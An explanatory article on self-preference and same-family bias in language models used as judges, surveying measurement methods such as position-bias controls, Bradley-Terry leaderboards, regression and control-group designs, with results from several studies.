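# Self-preference bias when language models rate outputs from their own model family

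## Language models as raters of other models

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to write text, such as answers, essays and computer code. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used LLMs to grade text, including text written by other models, a practice usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that grades is called the judge, or rater, and the model whose output it grades is called the candidate. Judges have several biases, including a tendency to score their own outputs, and sometimes those of related models, higher than an unrelated judge scores the same text.

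Language models became common as judges because human judges are slow and expensive, and because much of what models write, such as a travel article, has no answer key that a program could check it against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early case for the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions (MT-bench), collected answers from six models, and compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, with about 3,000 votes from human labellers, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81%.

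Those percentages somewhat overstate the judges' skill, because two raters who guess will also agree sometimes. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine developers on the MT-bench comparisons. The judges matched the human labels in 79% to 85% of cases, but scored only 0.38 to 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 perfect agreement. On a harder benchmark with objectively correct answers, kappa ranged far more widely, from 0.27 to 0.88. Much of the research on self-preference tries to distinguish bias from lack of skill, since either can lead a judge to the same wrong verdict.

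Developers use ratings by language models to rank models, select preferred answers for training data and guide development, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026). A judge's score can also serve as the reward in training, which is the number a model is trained to increase. On public leaderboards, model judges determine the rankings. For instance, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models by blind comparisons of the files they produce for work tasks from 44 occupations. Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, have begun to receive public ratings, some of which may come from other agents.

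The instructions to a judge can be short. A typical prompt runs something like this:

> Read the question and the answer below. Rate the answer from 1 (useless) to 10 (excellent), considering whether it is correct, clear and helpful. Explain your rating in two or three sentences, then write the number alone on the last line. [The question and the candidate's answer follow.]

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a prompt template with much the same parts. Such a prompt doesn't identify the author of the answer, so a judge that favours answers from its own model family must be responding to something in the text.

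### Rating formats

The prompt above uses direct scoring, also called pointwise scoring, in which the judge receives one answer and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. A yes/no rubric lists specific requirements, and the judge marks each as met or not met. For a summary of a contract, the list might include "names both parties" and "gives the termination date".

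Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so six models make 15 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Direct scoring avoids that, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it can miss small differences and that scores may shift when the judge changes. It is still the natural choice for users who need an absolute grade; *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling (building the scorer that supplies training rewards) and educational feedback among its uses. Rubrics take more preparation. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test on long professional documents with 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks. The judge receives one criterion at a time, without the candidate's name, and the headline measure counts an attempt only if it meets every criterion.

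Any of these formats can include a reference answer, which helps a good deal in mathematics. Without one, a confidently worded wrong answer can mislead a judge that solves the same problem correctly on its own. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments under the default prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference. GPT-4 had written the reference itself, so it was in effect grading other models' answers against its own.

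### Position bias and the order of a pair

Any study of favouritism that uses pairwise comparison must first deal with position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed the judges each pair in both orders. Although the prompt told the judges to ignore the order, GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46%, and Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, in 24%. Zheng and colleagues noted that such similar answers make this a hard test, but a judge without position bias would have favoured each position about equally often when its verdicts were inconsistent, and most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer.

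Newer judges vary widely in position bias, which Norman and colleagues define as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts that go to one position when every pair appears in both orders. Their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 to 0.192, and the highest figure means that one position won about 69% of the time. The favored position also varies. On a set of article summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 that depended on the order. The judge chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. The same model showed a mild bias of 0.041 in the tests by Norman and colleagues, so low bias on one task does not guarantee low bias on another.

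Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the worst position bias of the 21 judges but also the highest consistency across repeated runs, at 0.992. The usual check is to judge each pair in both orders and look for position flips, the term *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses for cases where swapping the answers changes which one wins. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if an answer won in both orders and treated a flip as a tie. They also suggested randomizing the order, which takes fewer judgments and works on average over many comparisons.

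Showing a judge each pair of answers in both orders cancels position bias because each answer appears once in the favoured position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 69% of the time, each answer can expect 0.69 + 0.31 = 1 win across the two orders, an even result. Family preference, the extra support a judge gives to other models of its own family, doesn't cancel this way because it follows the answer from one position to the other. *Who Judges Matters* therefore calls for separate tests of the two biases. A study that always put the related model's answer first couldn't tell them apart.

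Direct scoring and rubrics are also subject to some position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) examined rubrics that describe each possible score in a list, a format increasingly used to train models on tasks where answers are hard to check. They found that judges favored scores at particular positions in the list. Randomly reordering the options a few times reduced the resulting error for most models.

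### From single ratings to a reputation

A reputation score summarizes the ratings a model or agent has received so far, and others use it to decide whom to trust or employ. The simplest summary is an average. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for public registries of AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In an early draft of the standard, a client, "human or agent", gives a score from 0 to 100, and the registry reports the number of scores and their mean. For example, ratings of 90, 70, 85 and 95 average 85, and a fifth rating of 40 lowers the average to 76.

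Averaging ratings makes sense only if an 85 from one rater means roughly the same as an 85 from another. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the deployed registries, which let each rater choose what the number measures. By mid-May 2026 the registries held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. The researchers concluded that the scores could not work as a signal of trust, because the values weren't comparable, a single rating could move the total, and a fake rating typically cost a few cents or less. On each of the three blockchains they examined, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of coordinated false identities. Such fraud is a different problem from honest raters who share a bias. Ratings of one agent by another are also still rare, at least on Ethereum's main network, where OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent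 Trust Network?*, found that ordinary accounts gave most of the feedback up to June 2026, so for now models' ratings shape reputations mainly on leaderboards.

Leaderboards that rest on pairwise comparisons usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits sports teams. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains, each language model becomes a player and each verdict the result of a match. Every player has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is

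P(A beats B) = a / (a + b),

where a and b are the two strengths. Suppose A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B, and B wins 20 of 30 with C. The strengths that fit are in the ratio 3 to 1 for A and B, and 2 to 1 for B and C. If C has strength 1, then B has 2 and A has 6. A and C never met, yet the model predicts that A would beat C in 6 of 7 comparisons, or about 86%. With more matches the results rarely fit together so neatly, and the procedure picks the strengths that make the whole record most probable. Ties can enter as half a win for each side, as they do in the rankings of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and runs leaderboards.

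Most leaderboards then convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which a model ten times as strong as another scores 400 points higher. If C is set at 1000, B scores 1120 and A scores 1311. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, because doubling every strength would change no prediction. Each leaderboard therefore has to choose an anchor. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis sets one DeepSeek model at 1600.

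Both methods, in their basic form, treat all judges as equally good. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn that this can bias a leaderboard, and that more data may then only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Their version of the Bradley-Terry model uses the same comparisons to estimate a number for each judge that measures how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. This helps when judges are merely noisy, but a single number per judge can't represent one that rates other families' models accurately and its own family's too generously.

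### What counts as a model family

A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Members usually share training data, design and training methods, though some models are hard to assign to a family.

Different sizes of one release are easy to group as a family, though even they can behave differently as judges. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of 0.125. Successive versions are harder to group. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of GPT-4o remains in GPT-5.4.

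Fine-tunes, which are existing models that someone has trained further, can belong to two families at once. Vicuna's makers, for example, trained Meta's LLaMA on conversations that users had held with OpenAI's ChatGPT and then shared. When Zheng and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA on only about 3,000 of these conversations, its average mark from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on a standard knowledge test rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. They concluded that a small dataset can quickly teach a style that GPT-4 prefers, and added that humans approximately share the preference. The result therefore doesn't prove favouritism, but it shows how a model built on Meta's weights can learn a style that an OpenAI judge rates highly.

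Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, can make models from different companies related. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges that favour models trained on data from the judge or its relatives. The average bias score was 19.3% when the model that generated the training data was itself descended from the judge, 8.9% when the two belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they belonged to different series within a family. In these results, descent through data was associated with more bias than a shared brand. Grouping models by name is practical because product names are public and training data mostly isn't, but it misses some related models.

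### An early suspicion

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues examined whether model judges favour their own answers, a possible effect they called "self-enhancement bias", after a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 favoured itself with a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 with a 25% higher one. But these judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Citing limited data and small differences, they wrote that their study "cannot determine whether the models exhibit a self-enhancement bias". They added that a controlled experiment would be difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

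In October 2026, Google cautioned businesses that LLM judges may overrate their own outputs and those of models from the same family (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). Even a slight bias could matter when leaderboard scores are close. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the GDPval-AA ranking with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857. That nine-point gap corresponds to an expected win rate of about 51%, well within the margin of error. Artificial Analysis, which runs GDPval-AA, uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for pairwise grading in another benchmark, AA-Briefcase. It says this mix reduces bias toward the judges' own families. All three companies also make models that such leaderboards rank.

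## Self-preference, and how it differs from being right

A judge that often picks its own answers may be biased, or it may write good answers. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. Strictly defined, self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output higher than an unrelated judge of equal skill would. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) used an early version of this definition, in which a model rates its own text above other text that human annotators find equally good.

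How often a judge picks its own answers doesn't measure self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If its answers are better on exactly those 70 questions, every verdict is correct. If they are better on only 50, the judge has wrongly picked its own at least 20 times. If they are better on 80, it has wrongly picked the rival's at least 10 times.

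A judge can also be inaccurate even when it picks itself exactly as many times as its answers are better. For example, a judge whose answers are better on 70 of 100 questions could pick itself on 55 of those 70, and on 15 of the 30 where the rival did better. It would pick itself 70 times in total, but 30 of its verdicts would be wrong, 15 in its own favour and 15 against.

### Justified and harmful self-preference

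The simplest way to tell a deserved preference from bias is to use questions whose answers can be checked. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used 500 mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and a set of short programming tasks that can be graded by running the code. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families acted as judges, comparing their own answers with those of the same seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

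To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the researchers kept only the cases where one of the two answers was right and the other wrong. They then calculated two percentages:

- **Justified share:** of the times the judge picked its own answer, how often that answer was the right one.
- **Harmful rate:** of the times the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, how often the judge picked its own anyway.

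On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, had a justified share of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Both can be true because the justified share is a percentage of the judge's votes for itself, while the harmful rate is a percentage of the cases where only the rival is right. For example, a judge might be the only one right in 280 cases and its rival the only one right in 10. If the judge picks itself in 275 of the 280 and in 9 of the 10, then 275 of its 284 votes for itself are justified (97%), but its harmful rate is 90%.

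Chen and colleagues concluded that strong models prefer their own outputs mostly for good reason. They also found that models doing better at a task tend to judge it better, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But the justified share is weaker evidence than it looks. In the invented example, a judge that always picked its own output without reading anything would be right in 280 of 290 cases, which is also 97%, and only its harmful rate of 100% would show that it wasn't judging.

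In the actual experiments, the harmful rate tended to rise with a model's skill, most clearly in mathematics and factual knowledge. Stronger models made fewer mistakes but were more likely to favor their own wrong answers. The 86% for Qwen2.5-72B is uncertain, however, because a model that strong rarely fails a problem that a weaker rival solves, which leaves few cases to measure. It is also an average that weights all seven rivals equally, regardless of how many cases each supplied. The rate was 100% against five of the rivals and close to 50% against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small.

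### Neutral judges in place of an answer key

For tasks without an answer key, a separate team (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the Surface*) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as neutral judges. Their neutral-judge score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the percentage in which the neutral judges pick that answer. A positive score suggests self-preference.

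One of their comparisons resembles the invented example of the judge that is too hard on itself. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time. The neutral judges picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which gives Qwen a score of −2.2 points. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing Qwen with Llama alone could make Qwen seem slightly biased toward itself.

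The score depends on how good the neutral judges are. In a check on 100 instructions, they preferred the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time and human annotators preferred it 63% of the time, but the judges and annotators agreed on only 74 individual verdicts. Errors that favour neither model cancel out in the totals, but if the neutral judges wrongly favour one model's style, the score treats that error as the tested judge's bias. The neutral judges were also not fully independent, since Gemini 1.5 Flash comes from Google, as does Gemma 2, one of the tested judges.

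A little mathematics shows what the score can and can't measure. *Beyond the Surface* treats a judge's opinion of an answer as the answer's true quality plus any favour the judge gives it. Let δ be the quality gap between the judge's answer and the rival's, and b the favour the judge gives itself. In the Bradley-Terry model, written with the logarithms of the strengths,

P(judge picks itself) = σ(δ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

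An unbiased judge would pick the same answer with probability σ(δ), and the neutral-judge score estimates the average difference between the two probabilities. With b = 0.5, if the answers are equally good, the judge picks its own 62% of the time instead of 50%, a score of 12 points. If its own answers are far better (δ = 3), it picks them 97% of the time instead of 95%, a score of 2 points. The same favouritism can thus produce quite different scores, depending on how good the rival's answers are.

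The team reported that larger judges are less biased. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a score of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had 2.1. This seems to contradict the rising harmful rates that Chen and colleagues found. The results differ partly because the neutral-judge score counts every comparison, and a strong model seldom has a worse answer to favour, and partly because weak judges often guess.

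### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the difference between how often a judge votes for itself and how often it deserves to win into two parts. Let a be the share of comparisons in which the judge's answer really is better, m the rate at which it votes for itself in those cases, and u the rate at which it votes for itself when its answer is worse. Then

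bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − m).

The first term, unearned credit, is the share of questions on which a judge picks its own answer when it is worse. The second, unrecognised merit, is the share on which it rejects its own answer when it is better. The judge above picked itself on 55 of the 70 questions where its answer was better and on 15 of the 30 where it was worse. Each term is therefore 0.15 and the bias is zero, although 30 of the 100 verdicts were wrong.

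Under this formula, a judge that guesses at random appears to favor its own answers if they are usually worse, and to disfavor them if they are usually better. A judge that flips a coin has u and m both at 0.5, so its bias is 0.5 − a. If its answers should win only 8% of the time, its bias is 42 points, about what Qwen2.5-0.5B scored. If they should win 90% of the time, its bias is −40 points.

Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on u, which corresponds to the harmful rate. But u covers only the questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one, and these are often questions the judge finds hard. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, so it may vote for a wrong answer whichever model wrote it.

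### Comparing one wrong answer with another

They correct for this with a control group. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival answered correctly, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model and record the probability that the judge votes for that one over the same right answer. If several other models got the question wrong, they average the results. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the excess, which is the extra support a wrong answer gets when the judge wrote it. They run every comparison with the answers in both orders, average the two results, and use a statistical test to check whether the mean excess is above zero.

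Suppose a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time. If it votes for other models' wrong answers 48% of the time, it is mostly bad at these questions. If it votes for other models' wrong answers only 20% of the time, authorship, or something correlated with it, accounts for the 30-point difference.

The researchers applied the test to 16 models on nine datasets, repeating four earlier lines of experiment. For tasks without an answer key, neutral models decided which answer was worse. The table gives some of the results. Votes are average probabilities in per cent, and the excess is in percentage points.

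| Judge | Task | Cases | Vote for own worse answer | Vote for others' worse answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 20 | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 50 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual knowledge | 58 | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | Factual knowledge | 123 | 43.2 | 42.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General instructions | 1,476 | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
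| Qwen2.5-32B | General instructions | 873 | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 104 | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for worse answers half the time whether or not it had written them, so the large neutral-judge score that made it look biased probably came from guessing. Qwen2.5-32B made far fewer mistakes on the same task, but a larger share of them favoured its own answers. Llama-3.3-70B showed a strong excess of such mistakes on factual questions and none in mathematics, so a judge that passes the test on one task may fail it on another.

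GPT-4's result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 voted for other models' inferior summaries far more than for its own. It may judge its own summaries more harshly, or the replacement summaries may have been better, since they came from strong models such as DeepSeek-V3. Two summaries can both be judged worse than a third without being equally bad. Such differences in quality could hide self-preference or create the appearance of it, a weakness that Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge for tasks without an answer key.

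The paper's best-known number, 89.6%, is the average percentage by which measured self-preference fell once the researchers subtracted the control group, although the abstract makes it sound as if it described the results that survived the test. Qwen2.5-72B's figure in mathematics, for instance, fell from 54.1 to 20.0, a drop of 63%, and Gemma-2-27B's on factual questions fell from 43.2 to 0.9, a drop of 98%. The average covers the 50 combinations of judge and task outside the news summaries. Where the subtraction left a negative figure, the drop counts as more than 100%, which raises the average.

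Most of what earlier studies measured was ordinary error, but the remaining bias may still matter. Of the 54 combinations, 28 still showed a statistically significant excess, when chance alone would produce about three. An excess of 10 or 20 points on the questions a judge gets wrong could change the result of a close contest.

An excess can also arise because the judge still holds the mistaken belief that led to its wrong answer, while another model's wrong answer may rest on a different mistake. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, the excess was 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B. For the other eight judges it was zero or slightly negative. Agreement with the final answer therefore can't fully explain the excess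 in the first three models, which must be responding to something else in their own text, such as the reasoning or the style.

The control group also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason step by step before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that this made judges favour their own wrong answers less. Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate in mathematics, for example, fell from 57% to 19%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment, the same model voted for its own wrong answers almost as often with reasoning (47%) as without it (50%), and its excess rose from 9 points to 19. Llama-3.3-70B's excess on factual questions fell from 23 points to 10. The runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of cases, so these are only rough estimates of the changes, but they don't support a general rule that reasoning removes the bias.

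### Eight recent models on clinical questions

Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked on a medical information platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst. The answers were shuffled, and the judges were not shown which model wrote each one.

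The study's main measure compares a model's ranking of its own answer with the average ranking the other seven judges give that answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the others rank it 3.5th on average, its advantage is 1.5 places. Across all questions and judges, the mean advantage was 1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight models favoured their own answers. The table gives the average places, where 1 is best.

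| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other judges gave them | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

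These figures again show that counting wins isn't enough to measure self-preference, because a judge's own answers may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99% of the competition, but the other judges also put it first overall. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own above 90%, while the other judges thought its answers were about average. Raw scores can mislead too, because they also depend on how strictly a judge marks. When the judges also scored the answers from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, a strict marker, gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above almost everything else. Ranking removes differences in strictness because every judge assigns the same eight places.

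The result was fairly robust. When judges ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions without any marking criteria, the mean advantage was 1.26 places, and showing them the authors' names changed it little. In 200 simulated patient consultations, the advantage was smaller but still clear, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

A small part of the 1.22 places is a by-product of the method. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, another model's answer has to move down one, which worsens the place that model gets from outsiders. With eight judges, this effect multiplies the mean advantage by 8/7, so the judges moved their own answers up by about 1.07 places.

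### Does the fixed answer meet the objection?

Keeping the answer fixed solves the first problem, that good models write good answers. Roytburg and colleagues object that a judge may choose wrongly no matter who wrote the answer. Whether keeping the answer fixed also resolves that objection depends on the judge.

Random guessing could explain the two Qwen models' apparent self-preference. A judge that ranked at random would place every answer at 4.5 on average, which would raise the standing of a model whose answers belong near the bottom. The other judges placed Qwen3.8-27B's answers at 7.0. If about one in eight of its own rankings were random and the rest agreed with the other judges, its advantage of 0.32 places would appear without any favouritism. For Qwen3.5-122B, about one in three rankings would have to be random.

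Guessing doesn't explain the results for the other six models. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were already close to the middle, so random rankings could account for at most 0.2 of the 2.94 places it gained. Claude Opus 5 would have lost places by guessing, since the other judges put its answers near the top.

But GPT-5.6 Sol could also be wrong without guessing. It might overvalue some feature that its own answers happen to have, such as a certain kind of evidence, and reward it just as much in other models' answers. Testing this would require checking where it ranks other models' answers that the outside judges also rank around 4.7. Ansari and colleagues don't report this comparison, but every judge ranked every answer, so their data should allow something close to it.

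Some of the judges may also be right to prefer their own answers. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answer first, and the outside judges, who ranked it second on average, may have missed real merits or favoured their own answers. Physicians had not finished their blind review of the answers when the study came out, so the study can show that these models rate their own answers higher than other models do, but not how often the answer they preferred was the worse one.

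## Preference for models of the same family

A developer worried about self-preference can have a model's answers graded by a larger or newer model of the same family instead of by the model itself. This works only if the judge does not favour outputs from its own family. Measurements of family preference need to exclude the judge's own outputs, because self-preference would otherwise be counted as family preference.

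Not every study excludes the judge's own answers when measuring family preference. Ansari and colleagues, for example, included them in the family figure for their clinical questions. Their judges ranked their own answers more than one place higher than outside judges did, so the figure could be positive even if no judge favoured another model from its family.

### Separate terms for self and family

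Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, estimated the two effects separately. They collected 596 prompts, about a third of them news articles to summarise and the rest mostly open-ended questions. Nine models answered every prompt: three Claude models, two GPT models, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. In November 2024 the same nine models scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained human annotators also scored each answer, and their average score served as the reference for its quality.

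The researchers then fitted a linear regression, which finds the numbers that best predict the judges' scores:

score = α + δ + β × S + γ × own + λ × sibling + η + ε

- S is the human score of the answer, and β is how closely the judge's scores follow it.
- α is a starting level shared by all judges, and δ raises or lowers every score from one judge, which allows for lenient and strict markers.
- "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so γ measures self-preference.
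- "Sibling" is 1 if another model of the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, so λ measures family preference.
- η allows for differences between the six qualities, since judges may mark conciseness more generously than helpfulness, and ε is the remaining error.

Suppose that for one GPT judge, α, δ and η add up to 0.15, β is 0.8, γ is 0.03 and λ is 0.02. Human annotators give 0.9 to three answers, one from Llama, one from another GPT model and one from the judge itself. The regression predicts that the judge will give 0.87 to Llama's answer, 0.89 to the other GPT model's and 0.90 to its own. "Own" and "sibling" are never both 1 for the same answer, so the regression adds only λ for the other GPT model's answer and only γ for the judge's own.

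GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the scores of both older Claude models. Self-preference was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for the older Claude models, and negative for the smaller Llama model. How a judge rates its own answers therefore does not reliably predict how it rates those of its family.

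The effects were small, with self-preference around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of that size could change the order of two strong models. The preference for models of the same family remained when the researchers controlled for answer length, dropped the weakest models, or used scores from another model family as the reference instead of human scores. In an older dataset with only two model judges, GPT-4 also favoured a model from its own family.

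There are still reasons to be cautious about these estimates. Three of the four families had only two models, so λ for each of those families depends on two models rating each other. The human scores were also noisy, with agreement between annotators averaging 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, partly because nearly all the answers got high marks. If a family's answers are better than the human scores indicate, its judges will look biased when they correctly rate those answers higher. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their estimates.

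A more basic problem is that the regression doesn't account for how other judges score the same answers. If GPT-3.5 wrote in a style that language models like and people don't, every model judge would score its answers higher than the human annotators did. But the sibling term applies only when the other GPT model is judging, so the regression would count that judge's higher scores as family preference and the other judges' equally high scores as error.

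### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*Who Judges Matters* (September 2026) examines same-family preference by comparing judges from four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from all four families to 194 prompts. Each judge rated all six pairings of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges).

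The researchers scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and averaged the scores from the two orders. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gave that family. The two scores in each pair add up to 1, and each family appears in three of the six pairs, so a judge's support for the four families always adds up to 6/3 = 2.

The results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. One way to look for bias is to compare the figures within a judge's row. The Qwen judge's support for Qwen was 0.620, and its average support for the other three families was (2 − 0.620) / 3 = 0.460, so it favoured its own family by 16 points. The Yi judge's support was 0.497 for Yi and 0.501 on average for the others, a gap of −0.4 points. By this measure, the Qwen judge appears heavily biased towards its own family, while the Yi judge appears almost unbiased.

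But Qwen's answers won most often overall and Yi's won least often, so even an unbiased judge would have supported Qwen more. Reading down a column avoids this problem, because the candidate stays the same and only the judge changes. The Qwen judge gave Qwen support of 0.620, while the other three judges gave it 0.544 on average. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, while the other three averaged 0.421. Both families received 7.6 points more from their own judge than from the others, a difference called the same-family lift.

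| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift (points) | Gap along the judge's row (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 | 5.6 |

A little algebra shows what goes wrong in the rows. Write the support that judge j gives candidate c as

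P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c),

where b is the candidate's general strength and g is whatever is special to that judge and that candidate. The four values of b add up to zero, so if one family has strength b, the other three average −b/3. Comparing the family with the others along a row therefore adds b + b/3, or 4b/3, to the result. In a column, b is the same for every judge and cancels. For Qwen, strength added 8.4 points to the row comparison, and for Yi it took away 8.0, which is the whole difference between the two gaps. Across the four families, the row gaps correlated at 0.95 with general strength and the lifts at −0.24.

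The average lift was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). As with the clinical rankings, part of this comes from the method, because a judge that raises one candidate must lower others. With four families, this multiplies the measured lift by 4/3, so the judges raised their own families by about 5 points.

### What the lift leaves open

A judge might also support models from its own family because their answers have real merits that other judges miss. To test this, the researchers had human annotators compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and the researchers excluded a third whose labels barely matched the others'. On the usable pairs, the estimated effect of a shared family on a judge's support went from 0.370 to 0.382 when the researchers added the human verdict to the statistical model. An effect of 0.37 on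 this scale raises a 50% win rate to about 59%.

This check offers little reassurance, because adding the human verdicts was bound to leave the estimate roughly unchanged. All four judges rated every pair, and each pair had one judge related to each candidate. Whichever answer the annotators preferred, family preference gave one related judge a reason to agree with them and the other a reason to disagree. The human verdicts therefore couldn't correlate with family membership. A more informative test would take the pairs on which a related judge disagreed with the unrelated ones and count how often the annotators agreed with the related judge. Without that test, the lift shows that judges' verdicts differ by model family, but not which judges are right.

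Position bias also makes the size of the effect harder to measure. The judges reversed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places, and Gemma did so in 78.8%. Ordinary indecision can't explain Gemma's rate, because a judge that picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently, gives conflicting verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Gemma must have been influenced by position, and its rate is consistent with a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time.

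The researchers scored every reversal as 0.5 for both answers, which hides any preference the judge had. When they kept only the consistent verdicts, the average lift rose to 21.1 points. They warn against treating this as a corrected estimate, because the consistent verdicts come disproportionately from steadier judges, such as Qwen, and perhaps from easier pairs.

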